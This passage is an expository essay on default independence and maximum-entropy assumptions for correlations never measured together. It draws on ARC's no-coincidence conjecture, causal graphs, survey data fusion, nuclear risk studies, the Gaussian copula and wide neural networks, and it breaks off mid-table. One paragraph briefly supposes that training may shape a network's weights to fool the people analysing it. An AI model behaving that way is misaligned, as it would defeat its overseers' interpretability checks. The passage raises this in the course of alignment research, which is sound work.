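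A set of distributions doesn't depend on how we describe the variables. If we know only that the two neurons above each have variance 5, Var(X) can be anywhere from 0 to 5, whether we calculate this from neurons or features. However, the set may not determine what to do. Walley's rule rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set, so it often leaves several options.

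*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studies how new information can also make a set of probabilities wider. In the XOR example, keep coin A fair, but suppose that coin B is independent of A and has an unknown bias. The chance that A is heads is 1/2. Now we learn that C is 1, so exactly one of the coins is heads. A is heads only if B is tails, and the chance of this could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be just as wide if C were 0, so we know before looking at C that we will lose our precise estimate. Walley's defenders can answer that the wide range is correct, because once we know C, the chance that A is heads depends on B's unknown bias.

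Someone who starts with no assumptions at all cannot learn from data. If their set of possibilities includes every way that one coin toss could relate to the next, then even after 1,000 heads in a row, the chance of another head could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Learning requires restricting that set, so this approach also needs something like a default, though possibly a much weaker one.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

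One can also defend presuming independence on the grounds that, although it will sometimes fail, its serious failures have reasons. In *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, Gowers proposes that when a sufficiently natural mathematical statement is surprising, it is true only if there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to appear equally often in π. If 11% of the digits were 3s, they would look for an explanation.

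Fermat's equation for cubes fits this pattern, because algebra explains why the independence estimate failed. If the principle also holds for neural networks, whenever the default is badly wrong there is a relation that someone could point out to correct it.

Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a precise version for logic circuits in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). Consider a reversible circuit C, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and for a random circuit each output has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros. If we treat these chances as independent, the probability that it never happens is

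(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit, but then the reason is obvious.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a fast program V can check such reasons. V takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some advice of reasonable length must make V accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice may do so. ("Fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time and length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.)

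V can accept a circuit without checking a proof that it has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ different scrambled inputs matter, so the chance that none of them produces n final zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. V may accept the circuit based on this observation, even if the circuit lacks property P. If the conjecture required V never to make such mistakes, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that short proofs exist for a huge class of statements that no known method can prove briefly. Most complexity theorists, and Neyman's group, believe that NP ≠ coNP.

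The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers report that small circuits with property P had very obvious structure. They had also proved a similar statement about graphs with far more triangles than expected, but thought that setting was too simple to be informative. One commenter objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that many facts about simple programs may have no explanation shorter than running the program. The researchers replied that a reason needn't be a proof, and that they don't expect explanations for ordinary luck. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them should happen by luck. Property P is so improbable that no circuit should have it by luck.

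The conjecture still seems to be open. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) treat it as unsettled in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* and propose random wide networks as a test case. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture would imply much stronger versions of itself. ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

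Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, according to Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026). Correlations in a scrambled network could have a reason that no analysis of the finished weights would uncover. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each new piece of structure as it appears during training. That isn't possible for a network somebody else has already trained, so failing to find a reason for a correlation there is much weaker evidence that none exists.

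### Critics of ARC's programme

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months working with ARC and was still unconvinced afterwards that proofs and statistical guesses belong in one theory. Simple distributions appear in both number theory and the colours of cats, so finding them in number theory doesn't show that proofs and statistics need a unified theory. Vaintrob thought ARC was using modest, sensible examples to defend a much more ambitious claim.

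A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson led Vaintrob to reconsider by clarifying the purpose of the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might always output 0 because it searches for a counterexample to a true theorem, in which case the explanation has to include the theorem. Or its output might depend on only three input bits, and a random rule gives 0 for all eight combinations of those bits one time in 256. A full account of why circuits have surprising properties needs both kinds of reason, and a single circuit could easily combine them.

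Vaintrob thinks that logic and cryptography will limit any fully general theory, and that the twin primes are a misleading example to start from. Vaintrob also thinks there is no single correct presumption of independence, because whether two parts of a circuit behave independently depends on the circuit. Researchers would therefore do better to study particular kinds of system than to look for a universal rule.

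David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a longer critique, which Hilton (2025) recommended in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who want to understand the objections to ARC's plans. Its three posts cover the search for explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection and the estimation of very small probabilities. One objection is that a very small estimate, such as a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸, means little if the errors in the rest of the calculation are far larger.

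Facts about the world make a default harder to justify. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words usually occur together in its training text. No analysis of the network's structure can show why they do, so an explanation of the model's success has to take a vast number of such regularities as given. That makes it hard to say which correlations still need a reason.

An ARC researcher replied that these were serious objections, but that ARC could first aim for a more limited goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. Matolcsi answered that such a theory would also have to deal with regularities in the data. After discussing it with others, the researcher largely agreed, since any model capable enough to be worrying will have learned from real data. The researcher still expected the problem to become easier to state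 once a theory of explanations existed, but now thought ARC should work on both at once.

Winer's account suggests that researchers may use samples to learn about the inputs, because nobody has designed nature to deceive them, but not to learn about the network, because training has optimized its weights to look good to people and possibly to fool them. A correlation between two neurons on 100 sampled inputs doesn't count as established until an analysis of the network accounts for it. This standard is much stricter than the one most interpretability researchers use, and ARC has spent little time working out the details. Winer also concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

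The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that analysing a computation can always estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling. The principle is informal because nobody has defined which methods count as analysis. ARC hoped to replace it with the purely formal goal of finding estimators that strictly beat sampling by a certain measure. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that such an estimator doesn't always exist. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. They consider this only slight evidence against the principle, but it removes what had looked like a way to search for good estimators without first defining what makes an argument good.

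## Which default does the causal structure favour?

We know which units in a neural network feed into which, but general arguments for a default don't use this information. It matters because correlations usually have causes, and the same variables can have different unmeasured correlations depending on what causes what.

A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach connected causes with probabilities through the common-cause principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Under this principle, if two events tend to happen together and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause, and the two events are independent once we know whether that cause occurred.

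The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady eat together, and on 10% of nights the restaurant serves them tainted food, which raises each actor's chance of illness from 10% to 80%. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 7.3% of nights, compared with 0.17² = 2.9% if their illnesses were independent.

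The causal Markov condition extends this idea to a whole graph. Once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product, over all variables, of p(xⱼ | the direct causes of xⱼ)

The condition can fail if the graph leaves out a common cause. The derivation in Arntzenius (2005), *Notes to Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, also requires the influences from outside the graph to be independent of each other. For a neural network, those influences are the pixels or words of the input, which are usually related. Two units with no input words in common can therefore be correlated even if no path of arrows connects them.

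### Three ways to connect X, Y and Z

Suppose that the two measured correlations in the running example are 0.6 instead of 0.9, and that all the relations are linear. The missing correlation then depends on the causal graph:

| Causal structure | Correlation of X and Z | Default that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Y feeds X and Z | 0.36 | Maximum entropy |
| X feeds Y, which feeds Z | 0.36 | Maximum entropy |
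| X and Z separately feed Y | 0 | Presumption of independence |
| Y and a hidden cause both feed X and Z | −0.28 to 1 | Worst-case treatment |

If Y feeds both X and Z, or the three form a chain with Y in the middle, X and Z are independent once we know Y, as maximum entropy assumes. Their correlation is therefore the product of their correlations with Y, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

If X and Z separately feed Y, then Y = 0.6X + 0.6Z + W, where W is independent of both. X and Z are now uncorrelated, but they become correlated once we know Y. For example, if Y is high and X is low, Z is probably high. Their correlation given Y is −0.56, so the assumption behind maximum entropy is wrong here.

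A hidden common cause of X and Z can give their correlation any value in the feasible range. Let Y and H be independent, each with variance 1. If X and Z both equal 0.6Y + 0.8H, their correlation is 1. If the sign of H is reversed in Z, the correlation is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

Strong correlations can rule out the graph in which X and Z separately cause Y. If both measured correlations are 0.9, the variance of W would have to be 1 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.62, which is impossible. In general, the squared correlations of two unconnected causes with Y cannot add up to more than 1.

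If the two measured correlations are both 0.6, they fit every graph in the table. An experiment can distinguish some of these graphs. Setting Y to a chosen value will change X and Z if Y feeds them, but not if they feed Y.

### Units in the same layer

In a neural network, the direction of computation is already known. Typically, all the units in a layer read the same units in the layer before. If those earlier units are independent and have variance 1, two units that read them with weights wᵢ and vᵢ have covariance

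w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

before the nonlinear function. This is zero only if the terms happen to cancel or the two units read different inputs. For example, x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃ have a correlation of 1/2 because they share x₂. Units in the same layer are therefore seldom exactly independent, although in a wide layer with random weights their correlations are small.

Suppose Y is in one layer, and X and Z are in the next. Y is then only one of their common causes, and the other units in its layer are H. If there are 100 of these other units, all independent, and each contributes to X and Z with a weight of 0.08 and a random sign, the correlation between X and Z is 0.36, give or take about 0.064. Maximum entropy is a good guess here because the other units' weights are unrelated to each other. There is less reason to expect unrelated weights after training, which adjusts all the weights for the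 same task.

If X and Z instead both feed into Y, their correlation is zero when they are input entries drawn independently, as in the experiments of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues. Deeper in the network, X and Z usually receive input from the same earlier units, so they may be correlated. If X, Y and Z are in three successive layers, X can also influence Z through the other units in Y's layer, so the three don't form a simple chain.

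The Markov condition does hold within a layer if we know the entire previous layer, because that layer determines every activation in the next one. This also avoids a well-known objection to Reichenbach, Nancy Cartwright's imaginary factory. The factory's process works at random 80% of the time, and whenever it works it makes both a useful chemical and a pollutant. The two products therefore remain correlated even when we know that the process has started. A deterministic network has no such randomness, but anyone who knows the whole previous layer on every input can compute X and Z, and so doesn't need a default assumption about their correlation.

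### Maximum entropy and causal direction

Maximum entropy uses no information about which variable causes which. Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, proves that it still gives the same joint distribution as the causal graph if each variable has at most one direct cause and we know the variable's distribution given that cause. When two variables both cause a third, maximum entropy can give a different distribution from the graph.

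The standard example is Pearl's puzzle. Three people, A, B and C, are invited to a party, and at first all eight combinations of guests are equally likely. A and B decide independently. C phones the host and stays at home if both of the others are coming. This excludes one combination, so maximum entropy gives each of the other seven a probability of 1/7. The chance that A comes falls from 1/2 to 3/7, and the chance that A and B both come falls from 1/4 to 1/7, or about 0.14. If A and B were still independent, the chance that both come would be 9/49, or about 0.18. Learning how C reacts has therefore made A and B correlated, even though C's decision has no effect on them.

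Norman Dalkey discovered the puzzle, according to a remark by Daniel Hunter that Janzing (2021) quotes in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl was the first to use it against maximum entropy.

Even in a chain, maximum entropy can be badly wrong if the measurements don't determine all the conditional distributions. In one of Janzing's examples, here with ten on/off units, each unit can be on only if the previous one is on. Eleven patterns are possible, and maximum entropy makes them equally likely. The first unit is then on 10/11 of the time, only because this allows more patterns later in the chain. Suppose we instead follow the direction of the arrows and give each unit an even chance of being on whenever it can be. The first unit is then on half the time, and the last is on one time in 1,024, compared with one in 11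 under maximum entropy.

Hunter (1989), in *Causality and maximum entropy updating*, proposed a solution for several causes with one effect. According to Lukasiewicz, Hunter treats information about the effect as statements about what would happen under each combination of causes, so learning it doesn't make the causes dependent. In 2006, Sun, Janzing and Schölkopf suggested a more general procedure, now called causal maximum entropy. It first chooses the most spread-out distribution for the causes, then the most spread-out distribution for the effect given the causes. In Pearl's puzzle, the four combinations of A and B stay equally likely, and C comes half the time unless both A and B come.

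Janzing justifies this order by assuming that the process that produces a cause and the process that turns it into an effect carry no information about each other. The argument applies when a mechanism enforces the restriction, as C's phone call does. If somebody merely tells us that the three guests didn't all come on a particular night, the correct answer is 1/7.

In the running example, where X and Z feed Y, causal maximum entropy sets the correlation between X and Z to 0 when their measured correlations with Y are both 0.6. When both are 0.9, zero isn't feasible, so the procedure gives the nearest feasible value, 0.62, and Y is then exactly (X + Z)/1.8. But if the graph also requires X and Z to be independent, no distribution fits the 0.9 measurements. Janzing gives a similar example with no solution and doesn't offer a general remedy.

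The product of factors from a causal graph isn't usually the maximum-entropy distribution, so it lacks the full worst-case guarantee for log loss. In *Entropy and Belief Networks*, Dalkey (1992) proves a weaker guarantee. If we know the joint distribution of each variable and its direct causes, the product's expected log loss is the same whatever else is true, even if the graph's independences are wrong.

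This guarantee doesn't cover two causes that nobody has recorded together. In the running example with correlations of 0.6, a Gaussian guess that sets r to 0 has an expected loss of 3.62 if the true r is 0, 4.08 if it is 0.36, and 4.91 if it is 1. The maximum-entropy guess has a loss of 3.81 in all three cases. Assuming independence because of the graph therefore improves the prediction slightly if the graph is right and makes it much worse if X and Z have a strong hidden common cause.

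### Finding arrows by merging datasets

If researchers don't know the causal graph, maximum entropy can sometimes help them infer it from separate recordings. Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and Janzing (2022), in *Obtaining Causal Information by Merging Datasets with MAXENT*, use the multipliers in the exponent of the maximum-entropy distribution. If the multipliers for a pair of variables are all zero, the measurements of that pair add nothing to what the other measurements already imply. Under certain assumptions, this means neither variable directly causes the other.

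The evaluation used simulated data with five possible causes of one effect, all on/off variables. It covered three types of graph, with 100 datasets of 1,000 samples for each. The method used only the average value of the effect when each cause was on and when it was off, one cause at a time. It found the direct causes about as well as a standard test that used all the variables together.

The result depends on knowing that the effect cannot influence the possible causes, which is easy to establish in a neural network. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is much less realistic for a handful of units from a wide layer. Without the causal order, data on pairs give only a list of candidate links. In theory the list includes every true link, but it also includes links between variables that only share an effect. Garrido Mejia and colleagues suggest using such a list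 to decide which variables to record together next.

*Estimating Joint interventional distributions from marginal interventional data* (Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) extends causal maximum entropy to data from experiments in which researchers set some of the variables themselves. That would suit neural networks, because anyone with access to the activations can change them.

### Faithfulness

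Methods that infer a causal graph from data often use a default called faithfulness, which is almost the opposite of the presumption of independence. Under faithfulness, we presume that two variables are dependent unless the graph requires them to be independent.

Faithfulness fails when influences along different paths cancel. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes Hesslow's example, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects are equally large, taking the pill is uncorrelated with thrombosis.

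Even a complete table of correlations may not reveal a cancellation. In the running example, suppose X feeds Y with weight 0.6, and Z = 0.9375Y − 0.5625X plus independent noise. The correlations are 0.6 between X and Y, 0.6 between Y and Z, and 0.6 × 0.9375 − 0.5625 = 0 between X and Z. We would get the same correlations if X and Z were unconnected and each fed Y.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that if nature draws the weights at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact cancellation is zero. But a near-cancellation can look like independence in a finite sample. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often this happens in random graphs with weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1. They looked for correlations that should not be zero but are very small, including correlations that remain after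 accounting for some of the other variables. For graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, the results were:

| Size below which a correlation counts as nearly zero | Graphs with at least one such correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | About 70% |

These figures are less alarming than they look. A single near-cancellation anywhere in the graph is enough to count, so the figures don't mean that a typical pair nearly cancels. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to control for, which makes 11,520 correlations.

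Near-cancellation is a worse problem in graphs that resemble neural networks than in trees. If one variable feeds eight others, which all feed a tenth, Uhler and colleagues' formula implies that over 99.99% of weight choices give at least one near-cancellation at the 0.01 level. For a tree with ten variables, the lower bound is 8.6%. Excluding small weights helps a lot in trees but barely helps in the layered graph, because so many paths can cancel each other.

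Knowing the causal order removes much of this difficulty. In a three-variable example, Uhler and colleagues point out that we can then test each arrow separately, so cancellations no longer matter. In a neural network, we can read the weights directly. The remaining danger is concluding from a zero correlation that one unit has no influence on another.

Training could also make cancellations more common than they would be with random weights. Suppose X feeds an output directly with weight 0.3, and also feeds Y with weight 0.5, which feeds the output with weight w. The total effect of X is 0.3 + 0.5w. If the correct output doesn't depend on X, training pushes this total towards zero, and w = −0.6 makes it zero without removing any of the three connections. This reasoning about training doesn't establish how often such cancellations occur. Language models show a related behaviour called self-repair,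 in which later parts of the model compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Garrido Mejia and colleagues mention a similar criticism of faithfulness in general, that natural mechanisms tend to be more structured than random draws.

Faithfulness can also fail without any cancellation if some variables completely determine others, as *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) discusses. For example, if one unit is an exact copy of Y, Y gives no further information about X once we know the copy, even if Y feeds X. In a neural network, earlier units determine all the later ones, so such exact redundancy is a real possibility.

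### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between assuming there is no hidden cause and allowing one of any strength. It estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change a conclusion.

In the running example with correlations of 0.6, Y accounts for 36% of the variance of X and of Z. Suppose a hidden cause accounts for at most a share s of the remaining variance of each. The correlation between X and Z must then be in the range

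0.36 ± 0.64s

The correlation takes its maximum-entropy value when s = 0 and can fall anywhere in the full feasible range when s = 1. A hidden cause that explains 10% of the remaining variance (s = 0.1) allows only correlations from 0.30 to 0.42. To reduce the correlation to zero, s would have to be about 0.56, which would make the hidden cause as important as Y.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed this approach for regression, where the usual worry is that a hidden variable influences both a supposed cause and its effect. Their robustness value is the minimum strength that hidden causes need to overturn the result. Suppose X and Z have a measured correlation of 0.36, and we want to know whether X influences Z. The robustness value is about 32%, which means a hidden cause could account for the entire correlation if it explained that share of both the variance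 of X and the variance in Z that X leaves unexplained.

The method requires no assumption about the distribution of the hidden causes, and it allows for several acting together. Researchers can use observed variables as a benchmark, for example by asking whether a hidden cause is likely to matter more than Y does. They still have to judge how strong the hidden causes could plausibly be, but that is often easier than guessing a correlation directly.

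For neural networks, a benchmark based on one unit can be misleading. The hidden causes of X and Z include all the other units in the previous layer, and these units together explain all the variance that Y doesn't. The share s is then 1, so the range is as wide as it would be with no default. Narrowing the range requires evidence that X and Z use those other units in unrelated ways, which researchers can check if they have the weights and the covariances of the previous layer.

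## What do statisticians do with variables never measured together?

Survey statisticians have dealt with the unmeasured correlation between X and Z for more than fifty years, without any weights to inspect. Suppose one survey asks people their age and income, another asks different people their age and spending, and an economist wants to know how spending varies with income. Combining the two surveys is called statistical matching, or data fusion. Age corresponds to Y, the variable that both experiments recorded.

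The customary solution is to assume conditional independence, which here means that income and spending are unrelated among people of the same age. *Statistical matching of non-Gaussian data* (2019) gives the missing covariance that this implies for Gaussian data. With one shared variable it is

Cov(income, spending) = Cov(income, age) Cov(age, spending) / Var(age)

This assumption gives the maximum-entropy completion, which has a zero in the precision matrix for the unmeasured pair. For example, if age has a correlation of 0.4 with income and 0.3 with spending, it implies a correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 between income and spending. But any value from −0.75 to 0.99 would fit both surveys equally well, so data from the two surveys can't show whether the assumption is right.

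### Okner's merged file

*Constructing a New Data Base from Existing Microdata Sets* (Okner, 1972) describes an early and much-debated merge of two datasets for a Brookings Institution study of how taxes fell on American families in 1966. A government survey of about 30,000 households covered family circumstances, assets and debts, but it understated incomes and left out capital gains. A file of about 87,000 tax returns had better income figures. Confidentiality rules prevented anyone from linking the two by name.

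Okner's team first worked out which surveyed families would have filed a tax return. A program then sorted the families and the real returns into 74 classes, based on marital status, age, number of dependants and main sources of income. For each surveyed taxpayer, it picked a random return from the same class. At first, the two main incomes could differ by no more than 2%. The program made 28,643 matches this way.

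The random choice imposes conditional independence. Suppose two families have the same wages, ages and number of children, but one owns valuable land. Each has the same chance of being matched with a tax return that shows large capital gains, so the merged file will show no link between land and capital gains beyond what the matching variables explain.

According to a volume from the US National Academies, the economist Christopher Sims pointed out this hidden assumption in 1972. Jon Peck, who had programmed the merge, defended it. Sims later added that matching is "almost bound to distort" the joint distribution where data are sparse. An unusual family has few close counterparts, so it tends to be matched with a more ordinary family's tax return.

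A merged file looks like real data because it has a complete row for every family, and the usual quality check doesn't test the correlation between variables that were never measured together. *Structural social capital and health in Italy* (2014), which merged two data files, quotes a standard from Susanne Rässler's 2002 book: a match succeeds if the merged file reproduces the distributions seen in the original samples. A file could pass whether the correlation between income and spending was −0.7 or 0.9.

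### Other assumptions, other answers

*Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence* (Koo, Lim and Sohn, 2026) points out that if we assume conditional independence when files are merged, the imported variable adds no predictive power. Once we know people's ages, their incomes in the merged file can't help us predict their spending. The assumption is safe if age almost determines income, but the National Academies volume notes that we could then use age in place of income and skip the merge.

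*Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) instead assumes that one of the shared variables is related to spending only through income. If that variable is age, its correlation with income (0.4) times the missing correlation between income and spending must equal its correlation with spending (0.3). The same surveys then give a correlation of 0.75 between income and spending, rather than 0.12. Statisticians have to choose between these answers using knowledge of how people earn and spend.

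Koo and colleagues start with the joint distribution that conditional independence implies, then shift probability towards combinations of values that are compatible under a cost function. For Gaussian data, an appropriate cost function recovers the true joint distribution exactly. But someone has to choose the function, and they can't tell from the two separate files which one is appropriate.

### Reporting a range, or collecting a few joint records

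Rässler (2004), in *Data Fusion*, stresses that traditional matching produces conditional independence even if the variables are actually dependent. Rässler's 2002 book instead sets the unidentifiable quantity to several values and fills in the missing data under each one, so that analysts can see how much their conclusions change. D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu's 2006 textbook *Statistical Matching* likewise treats the whole set of compatible distributions as part of the answer. The National Academies volume suggests a rougher test, in which analysts build three merged files that pair high and low values differently, repeat the analysis on each, and treat the results as open to question if they disagree.

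The range is often too wide to be useful, and a small sample that records everything together narrows it quickly. Suppose such a sample shows a correlation of 0.5 between income and spending among people of the same age. If we treat the correlations from the two large surveys as exact, the 95% ranges for the overall correlation are:

| People with all three variables recorded | Range for income and spending |
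|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 to 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.23 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.41 to 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 to 0.60 |

With 25 people, the range already excludes 0.12, the value implied by conditional independence. The large surveys contribute almost nothing because age explains little of either variable. The 100 joint records alone would give a range of 0.41 to 0.68.

A small sample also has error, and the National Academies volume cites 1990 work by Singh and colleagues on when such a sample is worth using. Assuming zero correlation at a given age produces an error equal to the true correlation, while the sample's typical error is about one over the square root of its size. The sample therefore needs about 100 people to do better than assuming zero if the true correlation is 0.1, and about 400 if it is 0.05.

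### Failures with a shared cause

In risk analysis, the missing relation is often between the failures of two safety devices. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a 2004 report for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues warn against assuming independence by default. In their example, two events have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. The probability that both happen is 0.0638 if they are independent, but Fréchet's bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.22 if their dependence is unknown.

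Their report also describes an intermediate approach for analysts who know the sign of a dependence but not its size, which is often the case. For example, components with the same manufacturer and repair history will probably tend to fail together. Assuming that they do raises the lower limit from 0 to 0.0638, which is the value under independence, so independence gives the most optimistic answer in the range. The upper limit stays at 0.22, so knowing the sign doesn't rule out the dangerous cases.

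*Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) explains how the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of US nuclear power plants, estimated the probability of multiple failures. The study calculated one probability for independent failures and another for fully dependent ones, then generally used their geometric mean, the square root of their product, as its single estimate. For two devices that each fail with probability p, the two limits are p² and p, so the estimate is p to the power 1.5.

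For three neighbouring control rods, the study used a weaker upper limit. Each rod failed with probability 10⁻⁴, so the probability of all three failing independently was 10⁻¹². The upper limit assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gave 10⁻⁶. The study took the geometric mean of the two limits, 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. In 1978 the Risk Assessment Review Group, a panel appointed to examine the study, wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".

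Samanta and Mitra add that the geometric mean underestimates joint failures more and more as single failures get rarer, because the independent value drags it down. They also describe a rival method that starts from experience. Fleming and Raabe had estimated what share of failures came from a shared cause, and found shares close to 0.1 to 0.2 for six types of component. With a share of 0.1, the chance that two devices both fail is roughly:

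| Chance that one device fails | Independence | Geometric mean | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

In the last row, the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 100,000. The 10% is also a default assumption when engineers apply it to new kinds of failure. Samanta and Mitra doubt that it suits human errors, such as an operator leaving the valves of several pumps closed after testing them one by one.

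There was a little direct evidence about the study's accuracy. In 659 reactor-years of operation, one test had found a reactor's emergency shutdown system out of order. From this the Review Group calculated about a 6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failure each time the system is needed, four to five times the study's estimate. One failure is weak evidence, because there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing at least one even if the study's figure were correct. The Review Group preferred to report bounds when data are this scarce, but added that the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful.

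### The Gaussian copula

Banks faced a similar problem when they pooled loans and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The safest, the senior tranche, typically lost money only after 20% of the pool had defaulted. Its value therefore depended on how often many borrowers defaulted together, which historical data rarely show.

A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each one behaves by itself. The Gaussian copula borrows this dependence from a joint Gaussian distribution. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, explain the version that became standard in credit pricing after a paper by David Li in 2000. Each company's assets have the value

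Aᵢ = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Eᵢ

where M is a market factor common to all companies, Eᵢ is specific to company i, and all of these are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A company defaults if its value falls below some threshold. Every pair of companies has the same correlation ρ, and they are all independent once we know M. The model was quick to compute and had only one correlation to estimate. By the end of 2004, the three main rating agencies were using it.

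A joint Gaussian model can match the correlation between two variables and still be badly wrong about how often both are extreme. Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 points from a joint Gaussian with correlation 0.7 and another 5,000 from a second distribution. The second had nearly the same correlation and the same Gaussian shape for each variable, but a different copula, the Gumbel. Both variables were more than 2 standard deviations above their means in 43 Gaussian points and 70 Gumbel points. At 3 standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5.

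The gap keeps widening further out. If one variable is above the threshold, the chance that the other is too is:

| Threshold in standard deviations | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 59% |
| 3 | 17% | 59% |
| 4 | 8% | 59% |

The coefficient of tail dependence is the chance that one variable exceeds a high quantile given that the other does, in the limit as that quantile rises. It is zero for a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, so the share of extremes that are joint shrinks toward zero. The joint Gaussian is also the maximum-entropy default, so the default here fits everything that was measured but is wrong in the tail.

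Market prices gave some warning. All the tranches of a pool depend on the same loans, so they should imply the same correlation, but under the Gaussian copula each tranche implied a different one. *Extracting information from structured credit markets*, from the Bank of England, reports that the model underweights the chance that many firms default together, and that a model allowing more extreme dependence matched traded prices better. Donnelly and Embrechts reject the popular claim that the formula caused the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They blame, among other things, careless lending and the belief that house prices could only rise, and note that many people already knew the model's flaws.

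### Running the network again

Okner couldn't ask the Internal Revenue Service for the surveyed families' own returns. Someone with access to a neural network can usually run it again, record X and Z on the same inputs, and measure the missing correlation directly. The survey methods are still relevant when researchers have only old recordings or the network's owner won't let them run it.

More runs help less with extremes, which are rare. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.7 and each has a Gaussian distribution. In a million inputs, the first will be more than 4 standard deviations above its mean about 32 times. The second will also be that high in two or three of those cases if the copula is Gaussian, and in about 19 if it is Gumbel, so a million inputs are enough to tell the two copulas apart. But the first activation is more than 6 standard deviations above its mean only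 about once in a billion inputs, so at that level the researcher again has to choose a copula without data.

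## How well do the defaults fit artificial networks?

The defaults fit best in a wide network whose weights are still random, as they are before training. Wu and colleagues studied this case in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

### Why width helps

Suppose a layer has n units, independent weights with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1. The variance of a weighted sum is then the sum of its n squared weights. Each squared weight averages 2/n, so the variance is about 2 at any width.

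The covariance of two different sums is the total of n products wᵢvᵢ. Each product is around 2/n in size but has a random sign, so they mostly cancel, leaving about √n × 2/n = 2/√n. The correlation between two units is therefore around 1/√n, which is 1/16 for 256 units and 1/64 for 4,096.

Ignoring these correlations causes limited error. The variance of a unit in the next layer includes 32,640 covariances, one for each pair of the 256 units it reads. Each is multiplied by two random weights, so these terms mostly cancel too. In a ReLU network of this width, assuming independence typically makes the variance about 6% too high or too low, and the error halves each time the width quadruples.

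There is no such cancellation when the same unit appears twice. After ReLU, the covariance of two units whose sums have variance 1 and covariance c is c/4 + c²/(4π) + …, and setting c = 1 gives the variance of a single unit:

| | First term only | First two terms | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
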